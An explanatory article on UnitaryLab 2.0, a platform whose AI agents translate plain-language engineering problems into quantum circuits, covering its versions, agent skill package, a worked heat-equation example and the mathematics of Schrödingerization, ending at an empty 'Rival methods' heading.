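# UnitaryLab 2.0: an AI platform that turns plain language into quantum circuits

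## What was launched, and the ideas needed to understand it

UnitaryLab 2.0 is a software platform that uses quantum algorithms to solve mathematical and engineering problems, which users describe in ordinary language. Youshu Quantum Technology, a Shanghai start-up founded by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, unveiled it on May 15, 2026. It reached the international press on June 3, when Kong (2026), in *Chinese AI lets everyday users command quantum computing with natural language*, reported that the company calls it the world's first agent-driven quantum computing platform. An agent here is a language model that plans steps, calls software tools and acts on the results. According to the company, agents choose the algorithm, schedule the computing resources, run the job and display the result, so users don't need to write code or understand quantum circuits.

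The company's Chinese name, 酉术量子, begins with 酉 (yǒu), the character Chinese mathematicians use for "unitary". The founders took it from 酉变换, "unitary transformation", according to 投资界's investment-news report *首发|酉术量子完成天使轮融资，上海交大团队破解量子计算“翻译”难题* (2026). A unitary operation is reversible and preserves total probability, and every elementary step of a quantum computer must be unitary. Many of the equations that engineers need to solve describe processes that are not unitary, and the company's business depends on a way to solve them on a quantum computer.

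Zhang Lei, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the chief executive, and Hu Junpeng is the chief technology officer. The central algorithms come from teams led by two other researchers at the university, Shi Jin and Nana Liu. Their method, Schrödingerization, adds one variable to a linear differential equation so that a quantum computer can simulate it by unitary steps. Before the company existed, all four wrote a central technical paper, *Quantum circuits for partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation* (2024), which gives explicit circuits for two standard equations. Zhang and Hu therefore know the theory at first hand, and the company they now run profits from that work.

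### The versions

The software existed before its launches. In August 2025 slides for a French summer school in applied mathematics, UnitaryLab (2025) offered participants a program for simulating differential equations with quantum algorithms. To activate it, they had to email a device number to Hu's university address and wait up to a day for a code.

Version 1.0 followed on November 22, 2025, as a university release. Some reports, including iChongqing's *Quantum Leap in Chongqing Boosts Computing for Finance, Energy and Healthcare*, date the debut to November 29, the day the university's Chongqing Institute of Artificial Intelligence showed it at that city's science hall. This version concentrated on differential equations. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *The World’s First—Officially Launched by SJTU* (2025) describes a built-in library of equations, among them the Black–Scholes equation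 for pricing financial options and the elastic wave equations that geologists use in exploration. Users entered the essential data of a problem, much as they would on a form, and the program did the conversion and calculation. Students could also edit a circuit on screen and watch what it did.

Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, let users operate this machinery through agents and natural language. The company opened version 2.5 for public testing in September 2026.

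The promise to the user hardly changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveils user-friendly quantum computing platform* (2025) already described version 1.0 as requiring no quantum knowledge and no manual coding. But a user of 1.0 still had to identify the type of problem, such as a heat equation, and supply its numbers. In 2.0, a language model has to work these out from a few sentences of prose, which is easier for the user but introduces a new source of mistakes.

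### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a weighted combination of the two, with weights called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit ends the combination and gives either 0 or 1. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size, so a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1.

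Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. The Hadamard gate is a standard example. A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and this one turns a definite 0 into equal amplitudes of about 0.707 for 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit at that point is like tossing a fair coin. A second coin toss would still give a random result, but applying the gate again before measuring returns the qubit to 0 with certainty. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add up to 1. Quantum algorithms get their power from arranging such cancellations to eliminate wrong answers.

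The 2023 tutorial *Quantum computing through the lens of control* explains that on some quantum computers, a gate is physically a microwave pulse with a chosen phase and frequency. Other machines use trapped ions or particles of light.

A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates ending in measurement. Formal definitions, such as the one in *Compile-Time Simplification of Classically Controlled Operations in Dynamic Circuits* (2026), pair a row of qubits, all starting at 0, with a row of ordinary bits that store the measured outcomes. The download page for the programming kit from UnitaryLab has a very small example, with two qubits and two gates:

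- `qc = Circuit(2)` creates the two qubits. Of the four possible readings 00, 01, 10 and 11, only 00 has any amplitude.
- `qc.h(0)` applies the Hadamard gate to the first qubit. Now 00 and 10 each have amplitude 0.707 (writing the first qubit first).
- `qc.cx(0,1)` flips the second qubit wherever the first is 1. The 10 becomes 11, and the amplitude sits on 00 and 11.

Measuring the two qubits now gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Neither qubit has a definite value before the measurement, but their results always match.

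Describing those two qubits took four amplitudes. Three qubits take eight, and n qubits take 2ⁿ. This doubling makes quantum computers interesting, but it also limits simulators, which are ordinary computer programs that calculate what a quantum circuit would do. A general-purpose simulator has to store every amplitude. The University of Rhode Island's *Quantum computing services at URI* recommends its simulator on ordinary processors for circuits of roughly 20 to 30 qubits. NVIDIA, the chip maker, reports simulating 33 qubits on one of its recent graphics processors, and up to 38 when 32 of them pool their memory. Using 32 times the memory adds only five qubits because each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes (2⁵ = 32).

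UnitaryLab sends circuits to a backend, which is the quantum computer or simulator that runs them. The university said that version 1.0 could connect to real quantum machines for technical verification and could also simulate circuits on everyday office computers. Simulating a circuit on an office computer is a faithful way to test a quantum algorithm, but it gives none of the speed of a quantum computer because an ordinary chip does all the computation.

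### An equation on a grid

Partial differential equations, or PDEs, describe how a quantity varies over space and time. A simple example is the heat equation, which for a thin rod is ∂u/∂t = a ∂²u/∂x², where u is the temperature, x the position, t the time and a a constant for the material. Under this equation, a point cools if it is hotter than the average of its neighbours and warms up if it is colder.

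To calculate with it, mathematicians replace the rod with a row of points a distance h apart. The temperature at each point changes at the rate a(left neighbour − 2 × own temperature + right neighbour)/h². For example, suppose four points have temperatures 0, 3, 4 and 0, with both ends kept at 0 and a and h equal to 1. The second point changes at a rate of 0 − 6 + 4 = −2, and the third at 3 − 8 + 0 = −5. After a tenth of a time unit, the temperatures are about 0, 2.8, 3.5 and 0.

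Two qubits have four amplitudes, so they can hold four numbers. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the temperatures are first divided by a common factor, here 5, which gives 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The factor has to be kept separately. In the same way, six qubits can hold the values at 64 grid points, because 2⁶ = 64. *Quantum simulation for the 1D heat equation with a central Gaussian barrier* used six qubits for position, and two, four or six more for the variable that Schrödingerization adds. Ten more position qubits would increase the number of grid points from 64 to 65,536.

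Getting the temperatures out is much harder. One measurement of six qubits returns six bits, which identify one of the 64 points, not all 64 temperatures. Hot points are more likely to turn up than cold ones, so estimating the whole profile means preparing and running the circuit many times and counting how often each point appears. It is therefore more practical to estimate a single summary number. Hu and colleagues estimated one, the sum of the squared temperatures, from 10,000 runs. With that many runs, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of up to about half a percentage point in a measured probability, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

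A simulator avoids this problem because it stores the amplitudes in memory. Hu and colleagues read their full temperature curves directly from a simulator. This is a legitimate way to check a circuit, but a quantum computer would not produce the complete curve in one run.

The mismatch behind the company's name is that quantum gates perform unitary operations, and heat flow is not unitary. *Unitaria* (2026), which presents a software library for quantum linear algebra, includes an operation that suits a quantum computer. It adds 1 to a number stored in qubits and wraps around at the top, so that with two qubits 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 0. Each result has exactly one predecessor, so subtracting 1 undoes the step. Averaging, by contrast, loses information. The numbers 3 and 5 average to 4, and so do 2 and 6, so the average alone doesn't show which pair it came from.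 Heat flow is a kind of continual averaging. In the four-point rod, the squares of the temperatures added up to 25 at the start and to about 20 a tenth of a time unit later, whereas a unitary operation would have left the sum at 25. No sequence of gates acting on the temperatures alone can reproduce that change for every starting profile, which is why Jin and Liu's method needs its extra variable.

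### What an agent does

Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on its own output. UnitaryLab's *quantum-skills* is a package of written instructions for AI agents. If a user asks an agent to solve the heat equation on a rod, the agent reads a general index, then an index of algorithms, then one for Schrödingerization, and finally a page on the one-dimensional heat equation before it writes any code. The package includes the instruction "Never skip to coding from this root file alone."

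The agent then has to run what it wrote. The rule for examples in UnitaryLab's *Quantum Simulators*, part of the same package, is to execute the circuit on a simulator and report at least one sign that it worked. That sign may be a comparison with a known or theoretical answer, but it may also be just the final state or the measured probabilities, which show only that the program ran.

Running the code is still useful because it catches some mistakes. The download page has a longer version of the two-qubit example that passes `qc` to the command that creates `qc`. Python would stop there with an error, and an agent that ran the line would notice. But running the code may not reveal that the agent has set up the wrong problem. Suppose the user's rod has insulated ends, so that no heat escapes, and the agent sets up a rod with its ends held at 0. The code runs, the circuit is correct and the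 result matches that of an ordinary solver given the same setup, but the answer is wrong for the user's rod. Someone who knows heat flow might notice. The platform's intended users may know their own field well enough to do so, but they are promised that they won't need to inspect the steps in between.

### Four claims

The case for UnitaryLab 2.0 comes down to four claims, and they are largely independent of one another.

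1. **The algorithms are sound.** Given a suitable equation, the circuit produces the right solution to a stated accuracy. *On the Schrödingerization method for linear non-unitary dynamics with optimal dependence* (2025) presents the method as a general framework for all linear PDEs and ordinary differential equations. Jin has said something stronger of the product. In 雍 (2025), in *全球首款量子科学计算平台“UnitaryLab 1.0”在渝亮相*, Jin describes version 1.0 as having achieved the solution, by quantum computing, of all linear PDEs in science and engineering. A method can cover an equation without any finished program doing so.
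2. **They are much faster than ordinary methods.** The university gave theoretical gains for version 1.0 of more than sixfold for three-dimensional equations, 25,000-fold for five dimensions and a trillionfold for nine, on grids with 128 points' worth of unknowns in each dimension.
3. **The agents translate problems correctly.** The equation, the boundary conditions, the algorithm and the circuit all match what the user meant.
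4. **People without quantum training can use the system.** Zhang told the news outlet Shanghai Observer that the company was making quantum scientific computing "an accessible and universal technology for everyone".

A mathematical proof can settle the first claim for equations that meet its assumptions, but it doesn't apply to the agents. Estimates of the number of operations address the second claim, though demonstrating a speedup would require a real quantum computer to beat a good ordinary program. Controlled tests show how often language models get quantum circuits right, and trials of similar systems show what happens when agents do the whole job. Neither measures UnitaryLab's own error rate. The record of use could support the fourth claim if it included untrained people getting correct answers, but a list of customers doesn't establish that. The company's own account is the best source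 on what the product is supposed to do, but it is weak evidence that the product does it.

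## From a written request to a result: the company's account

The company's description of UnitaryLab 2.0 omits two steps between choosing an algorithm and scheduling computing resources. Software has to generate the circuit and then compile it, rewriting it in gates that the chosen backend can perform. The full order is problem description, choice of algorithm, circuit generation, compilation, scheduling, execution, and finally plots and an explanation.

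Compilation matters mostly on real machines. Suppose ten qubits sit in a row and the hardware can apply two-qubit gates only to neighbours. If the algorithm needs a gate between the first qubit and the tenth, the compiler has to add eight swaps to make them neighbours, and each swap usually takes three two-qubit gates. One gate in the design becomes 25 on the machine, each with a chance of error. A simulator can skip the swaps because it can apply a gate to any pair of qubits.

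The sequence needs a language model only at the start, to interpret the request and pick the algorithm, and at the end, to explain the result. Ordinary software can do everything in between. How much an untrained user can rely on the platform depends partly on which steps the company has given to the language model, and its public tools give some indication of this.

### Two ways in

Most users are supposed to type a request to an agent. Programmers can instead use a lightweight interface, which Kong says saves researchers and developers from building a quantum environment from scratch.

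The public part of that route is a software development kit (SDK), a library that programmers call from their own Python code. The programmer builds a circuit from gates, runs it with `execute()`, draws it with `draw()` and gets a text description with `analyze()`. No agent takes part, so the programmer has to choose the algorithm and know what circuit it needs.

UnitaryLab distributes the kit for Windows, macOS and Linux, but only as compiled files. Outsiders can run it and compare its answers with those of other simulators, but they can't read the code that produces them. The download page also misspells the package name in its installation command, giving `pip install unitarlab` instead of `pip install unitarylab`. A person or an agent that copied the command would get an error, or someone else's software if anybody had registered the misspelt name. A person would probably spot the mistake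 after one failed attempt.

Two related products connect the company's tools to machines. UnitarySpark is a desktop workstation for research teams with budgets of about 100,000 yuan. According to 投资界, it combines an AI agent, quantum simulation on graphics processors and an API, which lets programs send jobs to outside quantum computers.

The other product, UnitaryClass, is for university teaching. 梁 (2026) reports from its November launch, in *六款AI创新平台与产品在渝集中发布 岐黄智算联合实验室*, that students write code in an online editor, check it on a simulator and then send it to a Chinese-made quantum computer. Using the simulator first is sensible because it can expose a faulty circuit before anyone uses machine time. But the fact that UnitaryClass sends code to this hardware doesn't establish where a request typed into UnitaryLab 2.0 will run.

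### What the packaged tools take over

The most detailed public documents are the instructions in quantum-skills, the package for AI agents. qBraid, a quantum software company with a similar system, defines skills as "reusable prompt templates and tools". A skill contains text for the language model to read and code for it to run.

UnitaryLab's *Quantum Skills Root Entrypoint* sorts its algorithms into nine categories: Schrödingerization, basic building blocks, linear systems, cryptography, Hamiltonian simulation, machine learning, eigenvalue problems, gradients and error correction. This range is much wider than that of version 1.0, which covered differential equations. The cryptography category includes three algorithms for attacking codes, one of which is Shor's method for factoring large numbers.

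Hamiltonian simulation is the category closest to the company's main method. A Hamiltonian, H, is a matrix that determines how a quantum state changes over time, and the circuit has to reproduce that change, e^(−iHt), for a given time t. Schrödingerization turns a heat problem into one of this form. UnitaryLab's *Hamiltonian Simulation* offers five ways to carry out the simulation, each with its own settings.

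The Trotter–Suzuki method, the easiest to picture, splits H into simple pieces and applies them in short alternating steps. Turning an object about two axes at once can be approximated similarly, by many small turns that alternate between the axes. The agent has to supply the number of steps and the "order", which sets how elaborately the steps are arranged. Doubling the number of steps makes the circuit about twice as long. It roughly halves the error in the first-order version and cuts it to about a quarter in the second-order version.

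UnitaryLab's *Trotter-Suzuki Hamiltonian Simulation Skill Guide* opens with a single command, `python ./scripts/algorithm.py`, which runs a prepared example, so the language model doesn't need to write that circuit. The package gives one description of the returned object for all five methods, listing the circuit, the result of the evolution and the total error.

The advantage of this division of work is that library code does the same thing at every run, so its developers can test it once for everybody, whereas a language model that writes a circuit gate by gate can make a new mistake each time. The model still has to choose the right tool and give it the right numbers. The error figure is useful too, but it only measures how closely the circuit approximates e^(−iHt), so it can be tiny even when the agent has entered the wrong H and the answer is useless.

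Prepared code can also be very narrow. UnitaryLab's *Variational Quantum Eigensolver (VQE)* covers a well-known method for finding the lowest energy of a quantum system, which chemists would like to use on molecules. The packaged version targets one fixed model of two interacting qubits, whose lowest energy is −√2, or about −1.41. That is fine for teaching, but if a chemist asked about a molecule, the agent would have to either say that the tool doesn't fit or write new code without most of the protection that tested code provides.

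UnitaryLab's default backend is the company's own simulator. If that isn't available, the agent should use Qiskit, IBM's open-source kit. For circuits that the user wants to tune by gradient methods, it should use PennyLane, another open-source library. The guide recommends the company's simulator for teaching, prototypes and "small to medium algorithm demos", and Qiskit for users who want a model of hardware noise or a way to run circuits on IBM's machines. An agent that followed this guide would therefore run an ordinary request on a simulator.

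Other people's agents can also use the package, which anyone can install with one command from a public registry. 投资界 reports that it is on 书生·端砚, a research platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory. 钛媒体's *全栈式量子科学计算平台企业酉术量子完成天使轮融资* lists a connection to a third-party platform for research agents among the company's completed work. Different language models may therefore use the same instructions, and stronger models may follow them better, so any error rate would apply only to a particular pairing of model and package. It is unclear whether the agents inside UnitaryLab 2.0 read these files, so quantum-skills is a guide to the company's design and may differ from the product.

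### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "How does heat spread along a one-metre rod whose ends are kept cold?" The company has published no record of such a session, so the illustration below uses the public instructions and ordinary physics to show what an agent would have to do.

The first difficulty is the word "how", because the question could reasonably be read as a request for a paragraph about heat conduction. Under the root instructions, the agent skips the software setup and stays with theory when a user wants a conceptual explanation, but not when the user wants to run something. The agent therefore has to infer that this user wants a calculation, or ask.

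If it does calculate, it needs a fully specified problem. Classiq's *Quantum Algorithm for Solving The 1D Heat Equation*, a worked example from another quantum software company, specifies the rod's thermal diffusivity (how quickly heat evens out in the material), its initial temperature profile and the temperature at its ends. The user has given only a length and the word "cold". The table lists a plausible choice for each missing item. The temperatures come from the standard solution of the heat equation with typical values for the metals.

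| Missing item | A plausible choice | What a wrong choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Copper, with a diffusivity of about 0.00011 m²/s | Stainless steel evens out heat more than 25 times more slowly. After ten minutes its middle is still at about 98°C, while copper's is at 52°C. |
| Starting temperature | 100°C in the middle, falling smoothly to 0°C at the ends | If the whole rod starts at 100°C, the middle of the copper rod is at about 66°C after ten minutes. |
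| Meaning of "cold" | 0°C at both ends | With ends at −20°C, the rod settles at −20°C. |
| Heat loss through the sides | None | A bare hot rod in a cool room loses heat faster than the calculation predicts. |
| Time span | Ten minutes | After one second almost nothing has changed. After a day the copper rod is uniformly cold. |
| Grid | 64 points, about 1.6 cm apart | A hot patch one centimetre wide can fall between two points and disappear. |
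| Accuracy | Within 1°C | A loose target can hide real differences, and a very strict one makes the circuit longer for no benefit. |
| Quantity to report | Temperature at the middle | A full temperature curve takes far more runs on a real quantum computer. |

The program would run normally with any of these choices, yet the material alone can move the answer by 46 degrees.

The user specified that the ends stay cold, but the agent could mistakenly simulate them as insulated. *1D Heat Equation in Python* (Gawith, 2025), a laboratory exercise at the University of Bath, has students simulate both cases. With cold ends, the copper rod in the table would cool almost to 0°C within a couple of hours, but with insulated ends the whole rod would stay at about 64°C indefinitely.

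With this smooth starting profile, a grid of eight points between the ends gives the cooling rate to within about 1%. Using thousands of points would waste effort, but eight would be far too few for a small hot patch. Because the right grid depends on the starting temperature profile, the agent can't fill in the table one row at a time.

The language model then has to select an algorithm. The request mentions neither differential equations nor Schrödingerization, so the model must classify heat conduction as a differential-equation problem and follow the instructions to the page on the one-dimensional heat equation. Classiq solves the same equation with a different method, the quantum singular value transformation, which applies a polynomial to the matrix that describes the problem.

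A mistake by the agent here could be hard to notice. Cooling happens over time, and the package sends "time evolution" to the Hamiltonian simulation tools. If the agent passed the heat equation's matrix directly to one of them, without the Schrödingerization step, the tool would correctly simulate a quantum particle in a box instead of a cooling rod. With the starting profile in the table, the sizes of the amplitudes would never change, so the plot would show a hot rod that never cools, though the reported error could still be close to zero.

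On the correct path, the library builds the circuit, with six qubits for position and perhaps six more for the extra variable. The agent has to choose the time step and how many qubits the extra variable gets, and both affect accuracy. In *Quantum simulation for the 1D heat equation with a central Gaussian barrier*, using more qubits for the extra variable or a shorter time step reduced the error relative to an ordinary matrix calculation.

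A twelve-qubit state has 4,096 amplitudes, which any laptop can store. The package's default rule sends the job to the company's simulator, so compilation and scheduling hardly matter. The job is small enough that it doesn't need a quantum computer, and an ordinary program can solve this rod problem in a fraction of a second. The example therefore tests only whether the system can translate the request.

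The simulator returns amplitudes, which the agent must convert back into temperatures using the common factor it saved at the start. If the software also rescales the final amplitudes, it must keep track of how much the total shrank. This profile keeps its shape as it cools and only gets smaller, so without that record the agent would plot the same curve at the start and after ten minutes, and the rod would again appear never to cool.

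A comparison with an ordinary solver would catch both of these mistakes if the solver itself works. Gawith's exercise begins with an explicit method, which calculates each new temperature directly from the previous ones. On a 64-point copper rod, that method becomes unstable if the time step is much longer than a second, and the temperatures swing to absurd values. The agent would then have to work out which of two conflicting answers to trust. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that the rod was steel if both programs assumed it was copper.

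The last step is the explanation. For this request, a good one would begin with the assumptions, such as "for a copper rod, hot in the middle, with no loss through its sides". A user who knows the rod is steel could correct that at once, without any knowledge of circuits. If the explanation gives only a graph and a sentence about heat flowing towards the cold ends, which is true of every rod in the table, the user has nothing to correct.

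### What the company has not disclosed

The company has not publicly named the language model behind UnitaryLab 2.0. A competitor, the Beijing company 国光量超, has been more open. In July 2026 it released QuantaMate OS, a system in which several agents divide up a quantum research project. *首个面向量子计算的多智能体操作系统发布* (张, 2026) identifies the system's model as Xenomi, which 国光量超 built itself and trained on quantum-related material. 国光量超 says it optimised Xenomi to limit invented answers but gives no figures. Naming the model doesn't prove its quality, but outsiders at least know which model to test.

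The number of algorithms in UnitaryLab 2.0 is also unclear. 投资界 calls the company's library complete but doesn't give a count. The nine categories in quantum-skills don't show the number either, because a category can contain several general tools or a single fixed example.

The company hasn't published figures for how often its agents choose the right equation, fill in the right values or reach the right answer. It also hasn't described how the platform checks a result before showing it, and the automated steps Kong reports don't include a check. The public package does require some sign that a circuit worked, but, as the previous section explained, the measured probabilities alone satisfy that rule. According to 张, the agents in QuantaMate OS review one another's work and ask the researcher to confirm when necessary. Youshu may do something similar, but its public account doesn't include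 it.

投资界 does not list any changes between versions 2.0 and 2.5. A new language model, more tools or a better check could each change the error rate considerably, so a result from one version may not hold for the other.

The company also cites NVIDIA, which 投资界 reports selected the workflow in which agents run simulations from ordinary language as an official success case. The report gives no test problem, accuracy figure or comparison. NVIDIA sells the graphics processors that run large quantum simulations, and chip makers publish customer stories to show what people do with their chips. The selection suggests that NVIDIA found the workflow worth showing, but it is weak evidence that the agents get their answers right.

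How the agent handles an incomplete request may be the most useful missing fact for someone without quantum training. The agent could ask what the rod is made of, assume copper and say so, or assume copper without telling the user. All three would fit the company's promise that users needn't write code or understand circuits, but only the first two give the user a chance to prevent the 46-degree error.

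## Mathematical proof: making ordinary equations fit a quantum computer

Schrödingerization is the best-supported part of the platform. Outsiders can check the method by hand, without the company's software, and researchers at Google have analysed it in detail. But the method covers only the step from an equation to a quantum circuit.

### Why gates cannot simply cool a rod

The four-point rod from the first section is small enough to write as a matrix equation. Its ends stay at 0, so only the two middle temperatures change, starting at 3 and 4. If u is the list of those two temperatures, heat flows according to du/dt = −Hu, where H is the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

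Because H is symmetric, it has patterns that it only multiplies by a number. It multiplies (1, 1) by 1 and (−1, 1) by 3. The starting temperatures are 3.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (−1, 1). As the rod cools, the (1, 1) part shrinks as e^(−t) and the (−1, 1) part as e^(−3t), so the difference between the two points fades faster than their average temperature. H is also non-negative, which means neither multiplier is below zero, so no pattern grows.

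Simulating H directly, as e^(−iHt), instead multiplies the two patterns by e^(−it) and e^(−3it). Both factors are complex numbers of size 1, so they rotate an amplitude without making it smaller.

Friction causes the same problem. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps exchanging height for speed and back, which is a kind of rotation that quantum gates handle well. Friction makes each swing smaller than the last, just as resistance damps the current in an electrical circuit.

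### One extra variable

In *Quantum simulation of partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation* (2022), Jin, Liu and Yu showed how to represent decay as a shift in position. Physical Review Letters published the work in 2024. The idea is easiest to follow for a single number that decays at rate a, where du/dt = −au and u(t) = e^(−at)u(0).

Introduce a new variable p and define v(t,p) = e^(−p)u(t). The slope of e^(−p) is −e^(−p), so ∂v/∂p = −v. The decay equation ∂v/∂t = −av can therefore also be written as

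∂v/∂t = a ∂v/∂p.

This equation describes a shape that slides to the left along the p axis at speed a. Sliding doesn't make the shape any smaller.

There is one difficulty. On the negative side of the axis e^(−p) grows without limit, and no quantum state can hold it. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced that half with a mirror image and started from v(0,p) = e^(−|p|)u(0), a sharp peak at zero with two equal tails. *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review of the field, describes the one-sided formula as a formal identity that needs some extension of this kind before a quantum computer can use it. With the mirror image in place, the solution is

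v(t,p) = e^(−|p + at|)u(0).

For any positive p, this equals e^(−p) × e^(−at)u(0), which is e^(−p)u(t). Multiplying by e^p recovers u(t). The method works because moving an exponential tail to the left has the same effect as scaling it down. The amplitude appears to decay at p > 0 because some of it has moved to p < 0.

The same steps work for a list of numbers. The equation becomes ∂v/∂t = H ∂v/∂p, and each pattern of H has its own peak. In the four-point rod, the peak for (1, 1) moves at speed 1 and the peak for (−1, 1) at speed 3.

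A Fourier transform then shows that gates can do this. It rewrites the shape along the p axis as a sum of waves e^(iηp), where η is the frequency. The slope of such a wave is iη times the wave itself, so the equation splits into a separate one for each frequency:

∂v̂/∂t = iηHv̂, with the solution v̂(t,η) = e^(iηHt)v̂(0,η).

Because ηH is symmetric, e^(iηHt) is unitary for every η. Each of these equations has the form of Schrödinger's equation, which governs how quantum systems change and gives the method its name. The frequency η affects only how fast the wave evolves, so a wave with η = 2 goes through the same evolution as one with η = 1, twice as fast.

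The quantum computer transforms the p register into frequencies, evolves all of them at once, transforms back and measures p. If the result is positive, the remaining qubits hold u(t), scaled to total probability 1. Any positive value works because the temperatures have the same proportions at every p > 0.

Many useful matrices aren't symmetric, so for an equation du/dt = Au, the method splits A into H₁ + iH₂, where H₁ and H₂ are both Hermitian (the complex version of symmetric). H₂ already produces unitary motion, so only H₁ needs the extra variable. In a damped spring, H₂ describes the oscillation and H₁ the friction. *Quantum simulation of classical RCL circuits via complexification and Schrödingerization* (2026) first tries a different conversion, which becomes unworkable as the electrical circuit grows, and then applies Schrödingerization to a damped oscillator. The result agrees well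 with the exact solution, but tracking the oscillator's two variables took 2,048 points along the p axis, which require 11 qubits.

### The chance of a useful result

The measurement of p can come out negative, and then the run has failed. For the single decaying number, the chance of success is the area under the squared shape to the right of zero, divided by the whole area:

P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−2(p + at)) dp ÷ ∫ e^(−2|p|) dp = e^(−2at)/2.

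Even before any decay, P is only 50%, because half of the mirrored peak lies on the wrong side. When at = 1, u has fallen to 37% of its starting value and P is about 6.8%, so a success takes 15 runs on average. When at = 3, u is down to 5% and P is about 0.12%, so a success takes around 800 runs.

For the copper rod of the previous section, ten minutes of cooling corresponds to at = 0.65, and about one run in seven succeeds. After an hour, the middle of the rod is at 2°C, and only one run in 5,000 succeeds. The method is therefore least likely to succeed when the solution has decayed almost to zero. A heated object that settles at a warm temperature is easier to handle, because much of the solution remains.

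Amplitude amplification reduces the number of repetitions. One round flips the sign of the amplitudes with p > 0, runs the circuit backwards, flips the sign of the initial state and runs the circuit forwards again. Every round turns the state by the same angle towards the successful outcomes, so the number of rounds grows as 1/√P, compared with 1/P for plain repetitions. *Unitaria* gives the same rule for a broad class of quantum algorithms that embed a non-unitary matrix in a larger unitary one.

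When at = 1, two rounds raise the chance of success from 6.8% to about 94%, using five passes through the circuit instead of 15 separate runs. When at = 3, it takes 22 rounds to make success nearly certain, using 45 passes instead of 800 runs. But the 45 passes form one unbroken computation, so a machine that makes occasional errors might complete hundreds of short runs and never finish the long one.

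A failed run can still be useful because it counts toward the success rate. P is proportional to the sum of the squared temperatures, so the success rate can be used to estimate that sum. Hu and colleagues obtained the summary number described in the first section this way, by measuring a single qubit of the p register that shows whether p is negative.

### From the equation to gates

The derivation so far treats p as a continuous line, but a circuit needs a finite number of points. Hu and colleagues give n_x qubits to position, for 2^(n_x) grid points, and n_p qubits to p. They have to cut off the p axis at both ends, and the discrete Fourier transform joins those ends. A peak that moves off the left end therefore reappears on the right, where the computer reads the answer. The axis must be long enough to prevent this even for the pattern that decays fastest. Doubling its length takes only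 one more qubit.

The next step is to express heat flow as movements along the grid. S⁻ moves every amplitude one place to the left, S⁺ moves every amplitude one place to the right, and I leaves every amplitude where it is. The expression "left neighbour − 2 × own temperature + right neighbour" then becomes S⁻ + S⁺ − 2I.

Moving by one place can change several bits in binary. Going from 2 to 3 changes one bit (010 to 011), but going from 3 to 4 changes three (011 to 100). Hu and colleagues therefore split the movement into n_x pieces according to how many bits change. Each piece only mixes pairs of positions such as 011 and 100, and its evolution can be carried out exactly by a short quantum circuit of Hadamard gates, a controlled rotation and CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1. Because the order of the pieces matters, the full circuit applies them in turn over many short time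 steps, using the Trotter–Suzuki approach from the previous section.

Each frequency also has to evolve at its own rate. The lowest qubit of the p register controls one application of the short step, the next qubit controls two, the next four, and so on. A register in state 101, which is binary for 5, triggers 4 + 1 applications. This avoids building a separate circuit for every frequency, but the number of applications doubles with each qubit added to the register.

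For the one-dimensional heat equation, Hu and colleagues give these upper limits on CNOT gates per time step, for n_x of at least 3:

- The basic block takes 9n_x² − 33n_x + 34 CNOTs, and the circuit uses it 2^(n_p − 1) times.
- The controlled version takes 16n_x² − 22n_x + 10, and the circuit uses it 2^(n_p) − 1 times.

Their largest heat test used four qubits for position and seven for the extra variable. At that size, the blocks take 46 and 178 CNOTs, so one time step takes 64 × 46 + 127 × 178 = 25,550 CNOTs. The test ran for 1,000 steps, so the whole circuit needs at most about 25.6 million CNOTs to follow 16 temperatures. With three qubits for the extra variable, a step would take 1,430 CNOTs.

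On a simulator, the circuits closely matched an ordinary calculation of the same converted equation. As the p register grew from three qubits to seven, the curves approached the direct solution of the original grid equations. This is good evidence that the circuits work as derived. The test was an easy one, though, because the height of the rod's heat profile fell by only about a quarter, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 28%.

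Their other example, the advection equation, describes a profile carried along by a steady flow. The motion is unitary, and estimating the slope from the points on both sides keeps the calculation unitary, but it creates false ripples wherever the profile jumps. Engineers often use the "upwind" method instead, which estimates the slope using only points on the side the flow comes from. It avoids the ripples by smearing the jump a little, but smearing loses information, so the method isn't unitary. Schrödingerization let Hu and colleagues use the upwind method anyway, and their solutions had no ripples.

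The general bound for the heat equation, ignoring logarithmic factors, is d²T²R³/(h⁴ε³) gates, where d is the number of space dimensions, T the simulated time, h the grid spacing and ε the permitted error. R is the size of the starting solution divided by the size of the final one, so it grows as heat drains away. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the bound by 16, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 8.

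### The theorem and the sharp corner

Jin and colleagues proved a more general result for any symmetric matrix H with at most s non-zero entries per row, none larger than H_max. The method calls a subroutine that supplies the entries of H, and each call is one query. The number of queries needed to prepare the solution at time t grows as R × s × t × H_max/ε, again without logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes this subroutine and a circuit that prepares the initial state are available. Its query count excludes the work of building them, which could be large for irregular data from a real engineering problem. Hu and colleagues avoided the subroutine by writing out every gate, but only for their two equations. The output is also a quantum state, so reading out a temperature curve takes extra work.

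Jin and colleagues noted a weakness in their method, the factor 1/ε, which better methods for related tasks didn't have. This factor comes from the sharp corner at the top of the peak e^(−|p|). Reproducing a corner with waves takes very high frequencies, and simulating a wave of frequency η takes about η times as much computation as simulating one of frequency 1. For an error of one in a million, the highest frequency needed is around a million.

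The peak doesn't need a corner, because the computer reads only p > 0 and the left half of the peak slides away from that region. The left half can therefore have almost any shape. In 2025, *On the Schrödingerization method for linear non-unitary dynamics with optimal dependence* replaced it with smooth curves and reported that the highest frequency then grows only as log(1/ε), a scaling the paper calls optimal. For an error of one part in a million, log(1/ε) is about 14, before constant factors.

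### Rival methods

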